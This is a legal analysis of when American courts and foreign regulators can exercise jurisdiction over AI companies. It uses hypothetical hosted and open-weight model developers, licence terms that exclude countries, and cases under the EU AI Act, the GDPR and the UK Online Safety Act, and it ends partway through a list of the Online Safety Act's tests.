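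Ohio should win the second case, in which Company A has 40,000 paying accounts in the state, worth $9.6 million a year. That is about four times as many accounts as the number of subscriptions the Ninth Circuit found sufficient in the Fenix case, though Fenix earned far more from its customers. Vermont's suit against Meta also supports this result. In 2002 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, upheld jurisdiction over an online company that regularly chose to do business with the state's residents. The Sixth Circuit's stricter rule for goods that arrive through distributors should not matter, because Company A has no distributor.

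Company A could still argue that it treats Ohio like everywhere else. That argument might work before judges who follow Kennedy's opinion or the Texas Supreme Court's Rotax ruling, although Rotax had no direct dealings with Texans.

A different claim could also change the result. If the attorney general sued Company A for training its model in Paris on photographs it took from Ohioans' public web pages, the 40,000 accounts would have much less to do with the case, because the people in the photographs might never have used the service. Ohio would have to argue that selling Ohioans the finished model was part of the same wrong, as the publishers argued against Perplexity. If the accounts date from after the wrong, Ohio would also face the problem that the Stokingers have with Armslist's later listings.

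In the third case, Company A does not offer its service in the United States. It blocks American internet addresses, refuses American billing addresses, and tells Americans in its terms not to sign up. Two thousand people in Ohio use it anyway, through VPNs that make them appear to be in Sweden, and pay with prepaid cards that show no American address. Ohio should lose, because Company A's only connections to the state come from users who deceived it. Company A could have predicted that some Americans would get around the block, but foreseeable use alone does not give Ohio power over it.

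Suppose that 300 of the 2,000 pay with cards issued by American banks, and that management knows this from an engineer's report. If Company A closes those accounts, it strengthens its case. If it keeps taking the money for a year, a court could treat the block as a formality and find that the company chose to serve those 300 people. The evidence might still be too weak for Ohio, because a card's issuing bank usually shows the customer's country but not the state, whereas the FTC needs only the country. The FTC would argue that Company A knew it was serving Americans and profited from them, and that since *Fuld* the agency may not have to show even that much. Company A's best answer would be that its block, though imperfect, makes it unreasonable to treat it like a company that openly accepted American customers.

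## Open-weight models

Company A decides whom to serve for as long as its service runs, while Company B makes nearly all of its decisions by the day it publishes its weights. Other people then copy, alter and host Company B's model. To have power over Company B, a court has to identify the company's own conduct among these events.

### From upload to injury

Suppose Company B uploads its weights to Hugging Face, an American company whose site is the main place where developers share open models. Company B attaches a licence and a page describing the model, where it wrongly says that doctors have tested the model's advice on drug doses. A volunteer in Brazil compresses the weights to run on an ordinary computer and posts the smaller version from his own account. A programmer in Texas fine-tunes that version, which means training it further, and removes its tendency to refuse risky questions.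 A clinic in Ohio downloads this version and relies on it, and a patient takes a dangerous dose.

| Step | Who acts | Is it Company B's own contact with Ohio? |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | Company B | It is the company's own act, but it connects the company with Hugging Face, not Ohio |
| Licence | Company B offers it and users accept it | Arguably, if people in Ohio accept it, though the offer is the same everywhere |
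| Download | The user | No, unless Company B approves users individually |
| Copying and compression | The volunteer | No |
| Fine-tuning | The programmer | No, even if the licence allows it |
| Hosting by another company | The host | Only if Company B arranged it |
| Harm | The clinic | No |

Chains like this are common. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre and colleagues analyzed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face. In the year to August 2025, lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other people's models, had the largest share of downloads among models less than a year old, at 16.4%. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had 9.6%.

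Many people therefore use a developer's model without visiting the developer's page. If the clinic is one of them, Company B can rely on *Hanson* and *Burger King*, because the volunteer, the programmer and the clinic all made their own choices.

### The licence as a contact

Ohio would probably begin with the licence, which can create a direct legal tie between Company B and people in the state. For example, Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025), the Hugging Face page for one of its open-weight models, tells users to give their full legal name, date of birth and organization before they download. Meta then grants them a free, worldwide right to use, modify and redistribute the model. In return, a business that puts the model in a product must display the words "Built with Llama". If the business breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence, and the business must delete the model.

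An Ohio company that builds on such a model takes on continuing duties to the developer and advertises the developer's brand to its own customers. A regulator could compare this to the franchise in *Burger King*. But Burger King negotiated with Rudzewicz, charged him and supervised his restaurant. Meta's licensees click a button and pay nothing, and Meta says in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that it cannot see what they type into a downloaded model or what comes out. This kind of licence is probably too weak a contact to support jurisdiction by itself. Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that many developers use for their weights, is weaker still because it requires little more than notices.

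Licences also specify which courts hear disputes. Meta's chooses those of California. The licence for Hunyuan 3D 2.0, a model from the Chinese company Tencent that generates three-dimensional objects, chooses those of Hong Kong (Tencent, 2025). Hays, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, warns American start-ups that adopting Chinese models can bind them to contracts shaped by Chinese regulation. That is a risk for licensees, but a state attorney general has not accepted the licence, so the clause does not decide where the state may sue. Similarly, Scrutinizer's clauses choosing German courts did not stop Plixer from suing in Maine.

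The licence also has little to do with Ohio's claim. The state would be suing over the false statement about doctors or the patient's injury, and neither arises from the terms under which Company B let people copy its files. The licence would matter more if the state challenged those terms, for instance as unfair to small businesses.

### What download counts show

Models on Hugging Face are open to everyone by default, but a developer can "gate" a model to learn more about its users. *Gated models*, a Hugging Face guide for publishers, explains that the developer can then ask users for information of its choice, including their country. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the developer can accept or reject each request and withdraw access later, although this does not erase a copy that the user already has.

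Approving a named person who has given an Ohio address is the developer's own act. A judge could treat it much as the First Circuit treated Scrutinizer, which served only customers it had accepted. Awkwardly, a developer that checks who is asking for its weights would then be easier to sue than one that lets anyone take them. Samsung's checks helped it in Indiana because it used them to turn buyers away. If a developer approves everyone who fills in the form, its checks would mainly prove that it knew where its users were.

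A developer sees much less without a gate. According to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, organizations on paid plans can see daily download totals for each model. Those on the most expensive plan can also buy a service that lists every request with its country and its region or city, and replaces the user's identity with a code. Company B could therefore pay to find out roughly how many requests come from Ohio.

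If Company B buys these logs, it can hardly deny that it knows about its users in Ohio. The Ninth Circuit's test in *Briskin* also covers a company that should have known about its customers, so even if Company B doesn't buy the logs, a regulator might argue that it should have known because it could have bought them. That argument seems a stretch, because it would make buying an optional product something like a legal duty. The regulator would also have to treat downloaders as customers, although they pay nothing and may never deal with the developer again.

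Download counts are also an imperfect guide to use. Longpre and colleagues give the example of a program for running models that automatically downloads one small model as part of its testing, although hardly anyone uses that model. Download counts can understate use too, because a hospital chain could download a model once and install it in forty clinics.

Download counts are most useful for separating popular models from obscure ones. Hugging Face found that about half of the models on its platform had fewer than 200 downloads in total, while the 200 most popular accounted for nearly half of all downloads. The graduate student in Tallinn probably has no users in Ohio, while the developer of one of the top 200 models can be almost certain that the model has users there. A higher count makes that prediction safer, but the use is still only foreseeable.

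Public statistics that break down models by country mostly cover where the models were made. Longpre and colleagues found that Chinese models had 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025 and American models 15.8%. Volunteers and international groups accounted for most of the rest. In March 2026, Hugging Face put the Chinese share for the previous year at 41%. The two sources cover different periods and probably count repackaged models differently. Neither shows how many of the people downloading Chinese models were American. CEPA's article cites venture capitalists' estimate that up to four in five AI start-ups in the United States depend on open-weight models from China, but an industry-wide estimate cannot show what one developer knew about one state.

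A Chinese developer's choice of platform may be better evidence. A post on Hugging Face notes that the site is not accessible in China, so a Chinese company that uploads a model there presumably wants users elsewhere. According to Tencent (2026), the company released its Hy3 model in July on both Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese platform. A regulator could say that the Hugging Face upload was for foreigners. But the same upload also reaches Brazil and India, so it suggests that Tencent wanted foreign users without showing that it wanted users in Ohio. The upload would help the FTC slightly more, because the FTC only has to connect the developer with the United States.

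### Hosting companies, partners and indirect profit

Uploading to Hugging Face also means dealing with an American company. This contact is more relevant than 3Commas's contract with Cloudflare in *Freeman*, since Hugging Face delivers the product itself to users. But Hugging Face serves users worldwide, and the contract connects Company B with Hugging Face's home state at most. Ohio cannot count it as a contact with Ohio, though the FTC can count it along with Company B's other American contacts.

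American cloud companies also host open-weight models and sell access to them. Microsoft's catalogue page *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* offers Meta's model, and Meta lists Amazon, Google, IBM and Oracle among its other partners. If a host takes the weights under a public licence without asking the developer, the listing is the host's act. If the developer agrees to the arrangement, helps the host adapt the model to its machines, announces the listing jointly or takes a share of the revenue, the developer has recruited a distributor, and the *Asahi* and *Nicastro* opinions apply much as they would to a maker of goods.

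Tencent has made such arrangements in Asia. It says it is working with Cafe24, a South Korean e-commerce platform, and Metelix, a Japanese AI company, which will offer Hy3 through their own services. If South Korea used the American test, its regulators could cite the Cafe24 arrangement as conduct aimed at their country, but not the fact that a Korean programmer found Hy3 on Hugging Face.

Free releases can also bring in money. When Tencent launched a paid 3D-generation service worldwide, it advertised that people had downloaded its free 3D models more than 3 million times from Hugging Face, and it offered new business users 200 free credits. The downloads helped advertise the paid service, which is a more direct benefit than the one the Court dismissed in *World-Wide Volkswagen*.

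However, the money comes from people who buy the paid service. If some of them are in Ohio, the developer has ordinary customers there, and Ohio should rely on those sales. Otherwise, Ohio can point only to a slightly higher download count in the developer's advertising. Some licences also allow for later deals. Meta required any company that already had more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, and Tencent set the limit for Hunyuan 3D 2.0 at 1 million. A developer that negotiates such a licence with an Ohio company has clearly made contact with Ohio, at least for claims about that company's use.

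### The same release for everyone

Company B's main defense is that it treated Ohio like everywhere else. Courts have become less willing to accept this defense from online companies. The Ninth Circuit rejected it in *Briskin*, as did the Vermont Supreme Court in the suit against Meta. But in both cases the court could identify the company's dealings with people in the state. Shopify collected data from a phone it allegedly knew was in California, and Meta sold advertising to Vermont businesses.

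Company B has no comparable dealings with Ohio. It holds no accounts there, collects no payments and keeps no record of what anyone asks the model. It is more like Rotax, the engine maker whose website offered a manual that anyone in the world could download. The Texas Supreme Court gave no weight to the chance that someone in Texas had downloaded it. A judge who follows *Briskin* could reach the same conclusion about Company B, since *Briskin* still requires contacts with the state that the company itself chose.

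The false statement about doctors hurts Company B's case. Ohio could argue under *Calder* that Company B made the statement to everyone who read its page, including people in Ohio, and that the deception took place where they read it. But the *Enquirer* article in *Calder* was about a Californian and her life in California, while Company B's page does not mention Ohio. Ohio would have a much better case if the page had said that the state's medical board had approved the model.

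### Licences that exclude countries

Some developers use their licences to exclude whole countries. The Meta and Tencent licences do not exclude the United States, but they show how much excluding it might help Company B.

Under its use policy for Llama 4, Meta doesn't license multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the European Union or companies based there. Both Llama 4 models released in April 2025 are multimodal. But the restriction doesn't apply to people who use a finished product that contains the model. A company based outside the EU may sell such products in the EU, and its staff in an EU office may work with the model. Meta therefore limits who can hold a licence but expects and permits use of the model in Europe.

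Suppose Company B copied this term and applied it to the United States. It could say it had no licensees in Ohio. But if a Canadian company put the model in a medical app and sold the app to Ohio hospitals, Company B would have approved the route the model took. A court that uses the pure stream-of-commerce test could count that approval against Company B, as it could against Company A in the case of the Portuguese app maker.

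Tencent's terms are stricter. The licence for Hunyuan 3D 2.0 does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. It bans use of the model and its output there, and under its terms any such use is "unlicensed and unauthorized". Tencent also forbids licensees to distribute the model in those places, including through an online service. Tencent (2025) kept these exclusions in its September licence for an image-generating model.

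The technical barriers do not always match the licence terms. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* records a Hugging Face notice that Meta had "disallowed access to this model in the EU" for its earlier Llama 3.2 models. On Tencent's page for Hunyuan 3D 2.0, a contributor with the username SeanYoungxh added a one-line setting to make Hugging Face refuse downloads from the EU. The setting does not block British or South Korean users, whom the licence also excludes.

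People can also get a blocked model from someone other than its developer. In *Systematic rejection for Llama models access*, a discussion on Hugging Face's forum, a user complained about being refused access to Meta's models and about the EU restriction. Another user suggested searching the site for other copies of the weights. Red Hat, an American software company, offers one such copy, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, under its own name.

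A licence term excluding Americans would give Company B some support for arguing that it had avoided the United States, even if it never enforced the term. Company B would have granted Americans no rights, so Ohio could no longer rely on the licence. The exclusion would also be some evidence of intent. In *Plixer*, the First Circuit counted it against Scrutinizer that its website had no notice telling Americans that the service was not for them.

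But the same court judged Scrutinizer by its conduct, and a notice would not have protected the company if it had ignored that notice. If Company B's logs showed thousands of American downloads a month from its own page, and it had never tried to stop them, a judge could reasonably treat the exclusion as a formality. Company B could not argue that barriers are too difficult to set up, because any developer can gate its model and ask for the user's country. Tencent's barrier took one line, although that setting works only for the EU.

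Even so, Ohio would gain little by showing that the exclusion was a formality. Without it, Company B is in the same position as a developer that posted its weights for everyone, and foreseeable or even known downloads do not give Ohio jurisdiction over such a developer. An unenforced exclusion would seriously weaken Company B's position only if it also had American customers or partners, because it would then have told the public that it stayed out of the country while earning money there.

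Excluding some places can also strengthen the case for jurisdiction in those the developer did not exclude. Illinois used the cigarette seller's refusal to ship to New York as evidence that the company had chosen to serve Illinois. An American regulator could likewise argue that Tencent chose to serve the United States, because it considered where its licence should apply and excluded only three other places. Tencent could reply that its reasons concerned only the excluded places, as Rotax's sanctions compliance did. That reply is weaker if Tencent was free to choose. Whether the EU's rules in effect forced the choice is a separate question of European law.

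Tencent later dropped the restriction. It released Hy3 under Apache 2.0, which has no territorial limit, and said that developers worldwide could use it. An EU user thanked the company for responding to feedback (ilintar, in *Thank you for the model and the license change!*). If Tencent made the change because Europeans asked for it, that is better evidence that it sought European users than a worldwide licence chosen without thought.

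### Models that strangers have altered

The programmer in Texas removed the model's safeguards, and Company B's licence may forbid that. Tencent's use policy, for example, bans circumventing the "safety guardrails" in Hunyuan 3D 2.0. Company B would argue that the stripped model is like the loose battery cell in *Myers*, which reached its buyer against Samsung's wishes.

The comparison is weak because Samsung screened its customers, while Company B let anyone download its weights. Open-weight licences commonly permit modification, so someone who fine-tunes the model on medical notes is doing what Company B invited. Only the removal of safeguards was unauthorized, and Company B knows that people remove them from popular models. If the Fifth Circuit meant in *Ethridge* that a maker must take precautions like Samsung's, a sentence in a licence would hardly be enough.

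Company B is better off than Samsung in another respect, because Samsung was paid for every cell, including those that ended up loose in vape shops. *Ford* rested on the benefits a company gets from a state's market. If Company B sells nothing in Ohio, it gets no such benefits, and the question of how its product was altered doesn't arise. Relatedness matters only if the developer has deliberately made contact with the state in some other way.

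Copying also makes it harder to measure the developer's conduct. Samsung itself shipped 2.9 million cells to Minnesota, whereas Company B uploads its weights once, and other people decide whether there will be ten copies in Ohio or ten thousand. A judge looking for the regular flow of sales that Justice Breyer found missing in *Nicastro* would be counting copies that other people made.

Company B also cannot cut off the supply as Samsung could have. Samsung kept shipping to Minnesota after it learned that vapers were using its cells, and the Minnesota court counted that knowledge against it. Company B's nearest equivalent would be to leave its page up after learning that clinics were using stripped versions. Taking the page down would show good faith and prevent some new copies, but the volunteer's and the programmer's versions would stay online.

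Courts would also have to decide whether the altered model was still Company B's product. Company B would have a better argument than Samsung had, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, whereas taking a cell out of a pack changes nothing inside the cell. The argument is less persuasive if the programmer removed only the refusals and the dangerous advice came from Company B's training.

The names of altered models may also matter. Meta requires anyone who uses Llama 4 to train or improve another model, and then releases that model, to put "Llama" at the start of its name. This requirement makes it hard for Meta to claim that it has no connection to such a model. Tencent, by contrast, requires anyone who offers a service built on Hunyuan 3D 2.0 to state that Tencent is not affiliated with the service and does not endorse it, although Tencent also encourages the label "Powered by Tencent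 Hunyuan".

The battery rulings would become directly relevant if Company B also ran a paid API and sold access to the same model to businesses in Ohio. It would then have made deliberate contact with the state, and the clinic would argue under *Ford* that it was injured in Ohio by a product that Company B sells there. Company B would answer, as in *Myers*, that the clinic's copy came through a different channel. Unlike Samsung, however, Company B opened that channel itself by releasing the weights for free. That difference would probably be decisive in most courts if the clinic had used the original weights. The outcome is much less certain if the clinic used a version that a stranger had altered.

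### Rulings about published code

In *Pavlovich*, the DVD case, the California Supreme Court found no jurisdiction over a defendant who had posted a program online. There was no evidence that anyone in California had downloaded it from the defendant's site. Company B could cite the ruling to argue that posting code is not an act aimed at a state just because its effects will be felt there. Ohio would distinguish the case if Company B's logs showed many Ohio downloads.

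The English case *Tulip Trading v. van der Laan* went the other way. Tulip, a Seychelles company owned by self-described Bitcoin inventor Craig Wright and his family, said that thieves had taken the private key that controlled its bitcoin. It sued the volunteer and professional developers of the software behind several Bitcoin networks, asking the court to make them change the code so that it could recover its property (Clifford Chance, *Is the decentralised governance of Bitcoin really a myth?*, 2023). The software included Bitcoin Core and Bitcoin Cash ABC, which are open source (Harbottle & Lewis, *High Court claim involving claimed Bitcoin creator*).

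The developers were outside England, so Tulip needed the court's permission to serve them. To get permission, a claimant must show that there is a serious issue to be tried, that the claim has one of the connections with England listed in the court's rules, and that England is the right place to hear it. The claimant doesn't have to show that the defendant deliberately made contact with England. According to Pardoe (2023), the High Court found no serious issue because Tulip had no realistic prospect of showing that the developers owed it the alleged duties, and cancelled the permission.

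In February 2023 the Court of Appeal reversed that decision. The High Court had found that Tulip was resident in England, and the developers did not contest this, so the appeal was only about whether Tulip had a serious case (Rosling King's *Tulip Trading Ltd v Van Der Laan & Others* (2023)). Lord Justice Birss held that it did, and thought there was "much to be said" for the view that the developers owed duties to bitcoin owners if their networks were not really decentralized. SCL's *The decentralised governance of bitcoin* (2023) points out that the court accepted only that the claim was arguable, and that it would need a significant development of English law to succeed.

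Tulip's residence would not have been enough for jurisdiction in the United States. In *Walden*, the gamblers' ties to Nevada did not give a Nevada court power over the officer who took their money. An American court would have asked what the developers had done toward the forum, and publishing code for the whole world counts for little. Under the English rules, people who had only written free software could face a suit in a country they had never tried to reach.

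Company B's position on the merits also differs from that of the developers in *Tulip*. Birss's argument depended on the developers being able to change everyone's software, which Tulip asked them to do. Company B can publish a corrected version of its model, but it cannot make the clinic install it. Neither *Pavlovich* nor *Tulip* concerned model weights, so a court could use them only as analogies in Company B's case.

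### Company B's three releases

Suppose Ohio's attorney general sues Company B in Ohio under the state's consumer law for the false statement about doctors, and the FTC is considering its own case. The outcome depends on how Company B released the model.

In a bare upload, Company B posts the weights on Hugging Face under Apache 2.0 and does nothing else. The model has 500,000 downloads worldwide, and Company B hasn't bought the logs. Ohio should lose because Company B directed nothing at the state, even though it foresaw users there and perhaps a few clinics read its page. The patient would have to sue the clinic or the Texas programmer, who may have no money.

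The FTC would have a better chance, though not a good one under the old test. It could cite the arrangement with Hugging Face and argue that many of the downloads were probably American. If those contacts don't meet the old test's minimum, the FTC would have to rely on *Fuld*. Both sides would then repeat the unsettled arguments about how far that ruling goes, but Company B could add that it would be unreasonable to make a company with no American income defend the case.

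Now suppose Company B releases the model with an American launch partner, a cloud company in Seattle. Company B's engineers adapt the model to run on the partner's computers, the two companies announce the release together, and Company B takes 10% of what the partner earns from the model. The FTC should win on jurisdiction even under the old test, because Company B deliberately entered the American market and was paid for doing so.

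Ohio's power over Company B depends on the partner's business there. For example, 900 Ohio companies might buy access to the model from the partner, whose catalogue repeats the statement about doctors. The California court in the Audi case treated a national sales agent as a sales agent for California, and by that reasoning Company B would have sought customers in Ohio. The Texas Supreme Court would want evidence that Company B had singled out Ohio. The Sixth Circuit requires additional conduct, so a federal judge in Ohio would probably check whether the contract made the partner Company B's sales agent or only sold it the right to host the model.

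The clinic would still be a poor example for Ohio, because it got its copy from the programmer, not the partner. Ohio should build its case around the 900 customers, who read the false statement in a catalogue that Company B helped to create. The claim would then relate directly to Company B's contact with the state, and Ohio would not have to argue about whose product the altered model was.

In the last version, Company B excludes the United States. Its licence grants no rights there, and its gated page asks for each user's country and rejects anyone who chooses the United States. The volunteer in Brazil posts his compressed copy without a gate, in breach of the licence, and the programmer and the clinic get the model from that copy. Ohio should lose, and the FTC probably should too, because Company B has done about as much as an open-weight developer can to stay out of the United States,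 short of not publishing, and it was strangers who brought the model in.

If Company B had left the gate off and its logs showed 40,000 American downloads a month, its licence term would protect it much less. The FTC could say that Company B knew the term was having no effect. But Company B would still have no American customers or partners, so its legal position would be roughly the same as after the bare upload. If it had instead quietly sold technical support to thirty American companies that were using the model in breach of its licence, a judge could ignore the exclusion and treat those contracts as paid business with Americans that Company B chose to accept.

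## Laws that apply because a model is used in the country

Purposeful availment is a rule of American constitutional law and does not bind regulators in other countries. A data protection authority in Rome or an online safety regulator in London can usually investigate and fine a foreign company if its own statute covers the company, without showing that the company made deliberate contact with the country. American law treats a statute's reach and a court's power over a foreign defendant as separate questions, but for a European regulator they are mostly one question, at least until it tries to collect a fine.

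An American attorney general normally has to sue for a penalty, but many European authorities can impose fines themselves. A company that objects to such a fine has to challenge it, often in the courts of the country whose jurisdiction it disputes.

Judges outside the United States may read a statute narrowly out of comity, the respect that one country's courts show for another country's authority. But most limits on a statute's reach come from its wording, and some statutes come close to applying just because a model is used in the country. To test that wording, suppose that Companies A and B are both in Seoul, so they are foreign in both Europe and the United States.

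### Placing a model on the EU market

The main rule in the EU's AI Act concerns supply and covers anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks, such as a large language model) on the EU market, wherever they are established. "Placing on the market" means supplying the product in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the supplier charges for it. The Act's preamble lists APIs and direct downloads among the ways to do this.

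Company A clearly meets this test once it opens accounts for German customers. Company B can't defend itself by pointing out that its weights are free, but it could argue that posting them on a page open to the whole world doesn't supply them to the EU in particular. A 2019 EU regulation on market surveillance gives that argument some support, because it treats goods on sale online as available in the EU only if the seller targets buyers there. That regulation also applies to AI systems, but it is unclear whether the same limit protects the publisher of a bare model.

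Company B may benefit more from its licence. According to the law firm Freshfields, providers of certain open-source general-purpose models may be exempt from key duties under the Act, including writing technical documentation and appointing a representative in the EU. The exemption doesn't cover the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

### Output used in the Union

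Article 2(1)(c) of the Act is much closer to a use-based test. It covers providers and deployers (organizations that use an AI system in their work) outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Holistic AI's *Article 2* reproduces the current provision.

Suppose a recruitment firm in Seoul uses an AI system to rank job applicants for a Korean manufacturer. The manufacturer forwards the ranking to its office in Lyon, which uses it to hire. The recruitment firm has no European customers and doesn't know that the Lyon office exists. Read literally, the clause covers both the firm and the system's developer, because somebody used the ranking in France. The clause is broader than a foreseeable-use test because it applies even if neither company could have predicted the use.

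Recital 22, in the Act's preamble, is narrower. It extends the Act to foreign providers and deployers to the extent that the output of their systems is "intended to be used" in the EU. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024), an article in the journal *Data Protection Ireland*, calls the difference in wording slight but material. Under the recital's wording, the Act would not cover the recruitment firm, because the firm intended its ranking for a client in Korea.

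In EU law a recital can help explain a provision but cannot override it, and "used" is not ambiguous, which favors the literal reading. The recital's stated purpose supports the other reading. That purpose is to stop companies from avoiding the Act by contracting work out to a firm abroad and bringing the results back, and a company that does this knows where the results are going. A court could also doubt whether a law is predictable enough if it binds people who cannot know that it applies to them. Until the EU's Court of Justice chooses between these readings, a cautious foreign firm has to allow for the literal one.

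The clause covers AI systems and does not mention general-purpose models. If Company B publishes only weights, and a Japanese company builds them into a system whose output reaches Lyon, the clause applies to the Japanese company. It would apply to Company B only if Company B also ran a finished product, such as a chatbot. Article 2 separately exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's prohibitions or transparency rules.

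The EU amended the Act in 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The changes to Article 2 mainly concern high-risk systems in products that other EU laws already regulate. The amendment did not change the clauses on placing products on the market and on output, which still match the 2024 text in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

### Developers that exclude the EU

The Act can also apply to a developer because of what its customers do. Suppose Company B first supplies its model to a software firm in Toronto, which builds it into a medical app and sells the app in Germany. The European Commission, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, addressed such cases in guidelines dated 18 July 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

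According to Freshfields, the developer generally counts as the model's provider in the EU, even though it supplied the model only to a firm in Toronto. If the developer has clearly excluded use in the EU, the Toronto firm becomes the provider instead and takes on the provider's duties.

In American component cases such as Rotax's, a maker can stay out of a market's courts if it does nothing to seek that market, but under the Commission's guidelines a developer has to act to avoid being covered. The guidelines' rule also doesn't require proof that the developer knew about the German sales, which makes it broader than Justice Brennan's test in *Asahi*.

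A developer's exclusion of the EU has to cover products sold there that contain the model. Meta's terms for Llama 4 would probably not be enough, because they let companies elsewhere sell such products in the EU. Tencent's broader ban for Hunyuan 3D 2.0 came much closer, although a model that only generates 3D objects may not count as general-purpose.

Under the guidelines, when a developer clearly excludes the EU, the duties pass to the firm that chose to sell in Germany, so the regulator can still pursue a firm with customers and income there. But in the United States, a court that dismisses a component maker does not make anyone else responsible for the maker's own conduct.

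The guidelines are only the European Commission's interpretation, and the Court of Justice could reject it. But for now the Commission decides whom to pursue, and its *General FAQ* says the guidelines help developers know what to expect from its enforcement. DLA Piper's list of later guidance, which runs to July 2026, includes no replacement for them.

### Offering a service: DeepSeek in Italy

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has a test more like the American one. Article 3(2) covers a company with no establishment in the EU when it processes the personal data of people in the EU, if the processing relates to offering them goods or services, paid or free, or to monitoring their behavior in the EU.

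According to the preamble, an offer requires it to be apparent that the company envisaged serving people in the EU. A website that people there can open is not enough. Signs include the use of a local language or currency and references to local customers. An American judge looking for purposeful direction would consider much the same evidence.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, applied the offering test to DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, soon after it became popular worldwide. On 28 January it sent questions to the two Chinese companies that run the service. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. Guido Scorza, a member of the authority, complained that the companies had refused to recognize its jurisdiction, according to Italpress'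 *DeepSeek, Scorza (Garante Privacy) "Regole valgono per tutti i Paesi"*.

On 30 January, the Garante found that the app was no longer in Apple's and Google's stores, but people in Italy could still open the website, and users who had already registered could still log in. In its decision that day, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), it concluded that the companies "unquestionably offer" the service to people in Italy and ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. It also found that they had broken the GDPR by, among other things, failing to appoint a representative in the EU and publishing their privacy policy only in English.

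The order covers in one sentence the question that took up most of the First Circuit's opinion in *Plixer*. It doesn't give a number of Italian users or mention Italian advertising or prices. If anything, the English-only privacy policy suggests that DeepSeek had not prepared its service for Italians. A court applying the preamble strictly could have required more evidence.

The facts still favored the Garante more than its reasoning shows. DeepSeek said that it had never entered the Italian market, but it also said that it had removed its app from the Italian stores, so the app had been available there. DeepSeek could respond that app stores distribute worldwide by default, but that doesn't explain why it kept serving registered Italian users after the Garante had written to it.

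The Garante called its order urgent and opened a fuller investigation at the same time, according to its press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The order covers only the service that the companies run. It doesn't affect an Italian firm that runs DeepSeek's published model weights on its own machines, because that firm sends no data to China.

### Monitoring: Clearview in Britain

The monitoring part of Article 3(2) can cover a company that has no customers in the country. Clearview AI, a Delaware company, copies photographs of faces from the public internet, converts each face into a set of numbers, and sells searches of the resulting database to police and national security agencies. A client uploads a photograph and gets back similar faces, with links to where they appeared. In October 2022 the database held more than 20 billion images and was growing by an estimated 75 million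 a day.

In May 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7,552,800 and issued an enforcement notice. British clients had run 721 searches while trying the service between June 2019 and March 2020. By the time of the fine, Clearview had no British presence, and its clients were in the United States and other countries such as Brazil and Panama. The Commissioner relied on the monitoring rule, which the UK kept in its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU.

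In October 2023 a tribunal held that Clearview's work for foreign police and security agencies fell outside the law. Two years later the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025) and ruled that the Commissioner had jurisdiction.

Clearview argued that only its clients monitored anybody, because they did the watching. It also said that it could not know whether any client had used its results to monitor someone in the UK. The judges held that the GDPR covers processing "related to" monitoring, including processing by one company that relates to monitoring by another. They also held that monitoring does not need a human observer, and that automatically collecting, sorting and storing data with a view to profiling people later can be enough.

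Clearview's other main argument was that, as a matter of comity, judges should choose the reading that extends a law least when it applies abroad. Its lawyer conceded that on an ordinary reading of the words Clearview would be in "grave difficulty". The judges refused to read the words artificially, because the legislators had expressly meant the provision to apply to companies abroad.

An American court would probably have reached the opposite result on the same facts. Clearview copied pictures from the whole web without singling out Britain, and under *Walden* the Commissioner could not have relied on where the people pictured lived. Clearview could hardly deny that a collection of that size includes British faces, but the tribunal did not need to ask what Clearview had foreseen.

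Clearview also had a limited ability to exclude people by location. After a settlement in Illinois, it stopped collecting face data from images whose metadata placed them in that state and blocked searches of photographs taken there. But it estimated that only about 2% of its images carried location data, so a similar block for Britain would miss most images taken there.

Clearview obtained permission to appeal in December 2025 (ICO, 2025, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*), and the Court of Appeal heard the case on 19–21 October 2026. Crane (2026, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal*) expected the case to interest data protection lawyers widely because it concerns the territorial scope of both the EU and UK versions of the law. Clearview told the judges that its technology does not monitor behavior and that an order to delete data could end its business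 (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The campaign group Privacy International argued that working for foreign police gives a company no exemption (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). No judgment had been reported as of early December 2026. A ruling for Clearview could narrow the test considerably.

If the Upper Tribunal's reading survives, it will matter to AI developers because most of them also copy large parts of the public web. Clearview arranged its data by person so that clients could find every picture of one face. A company that trains a language model usually doesn't, so it could argue that it is not preparing to profile anybody. That argument would be weaker if the company sold the model to businesses that use it to build profiles, since processing that relates to someone else's monitoring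 is enough for the law to apply.

The words "related to" may also extend the offering test. In an earlier English case, *Soriano*, an appeal judge assumed that the people whose data a company processes need not be the people to whom it offers a service, as long as the processing is related to the offer. Suppose Company A trained its model on photographs of Britons who never used it, then sold the model to other Britons. On the judge's assumption, those sales could bring the training under the UK GDPR. But nobody had contested the point in *Soriano*, so another court may not adopt it.

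### Links with the United Kingdom: 4chan

The UK's Online Safety Act has a looser test than the GDPR. Parliament wrote it for search engines and for services on which users share content, so it fits some chatbots better than others. The Act applies to a service that has "links with" the UK, and a regulator can establish a link in any of three ways:

- The service has a significant number of users in the UK. The Act doesn't define "significant".
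- The UK is one of the service's target markets.
- People in the UK can use the service, and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its content poses a material risk of significant harm to them.

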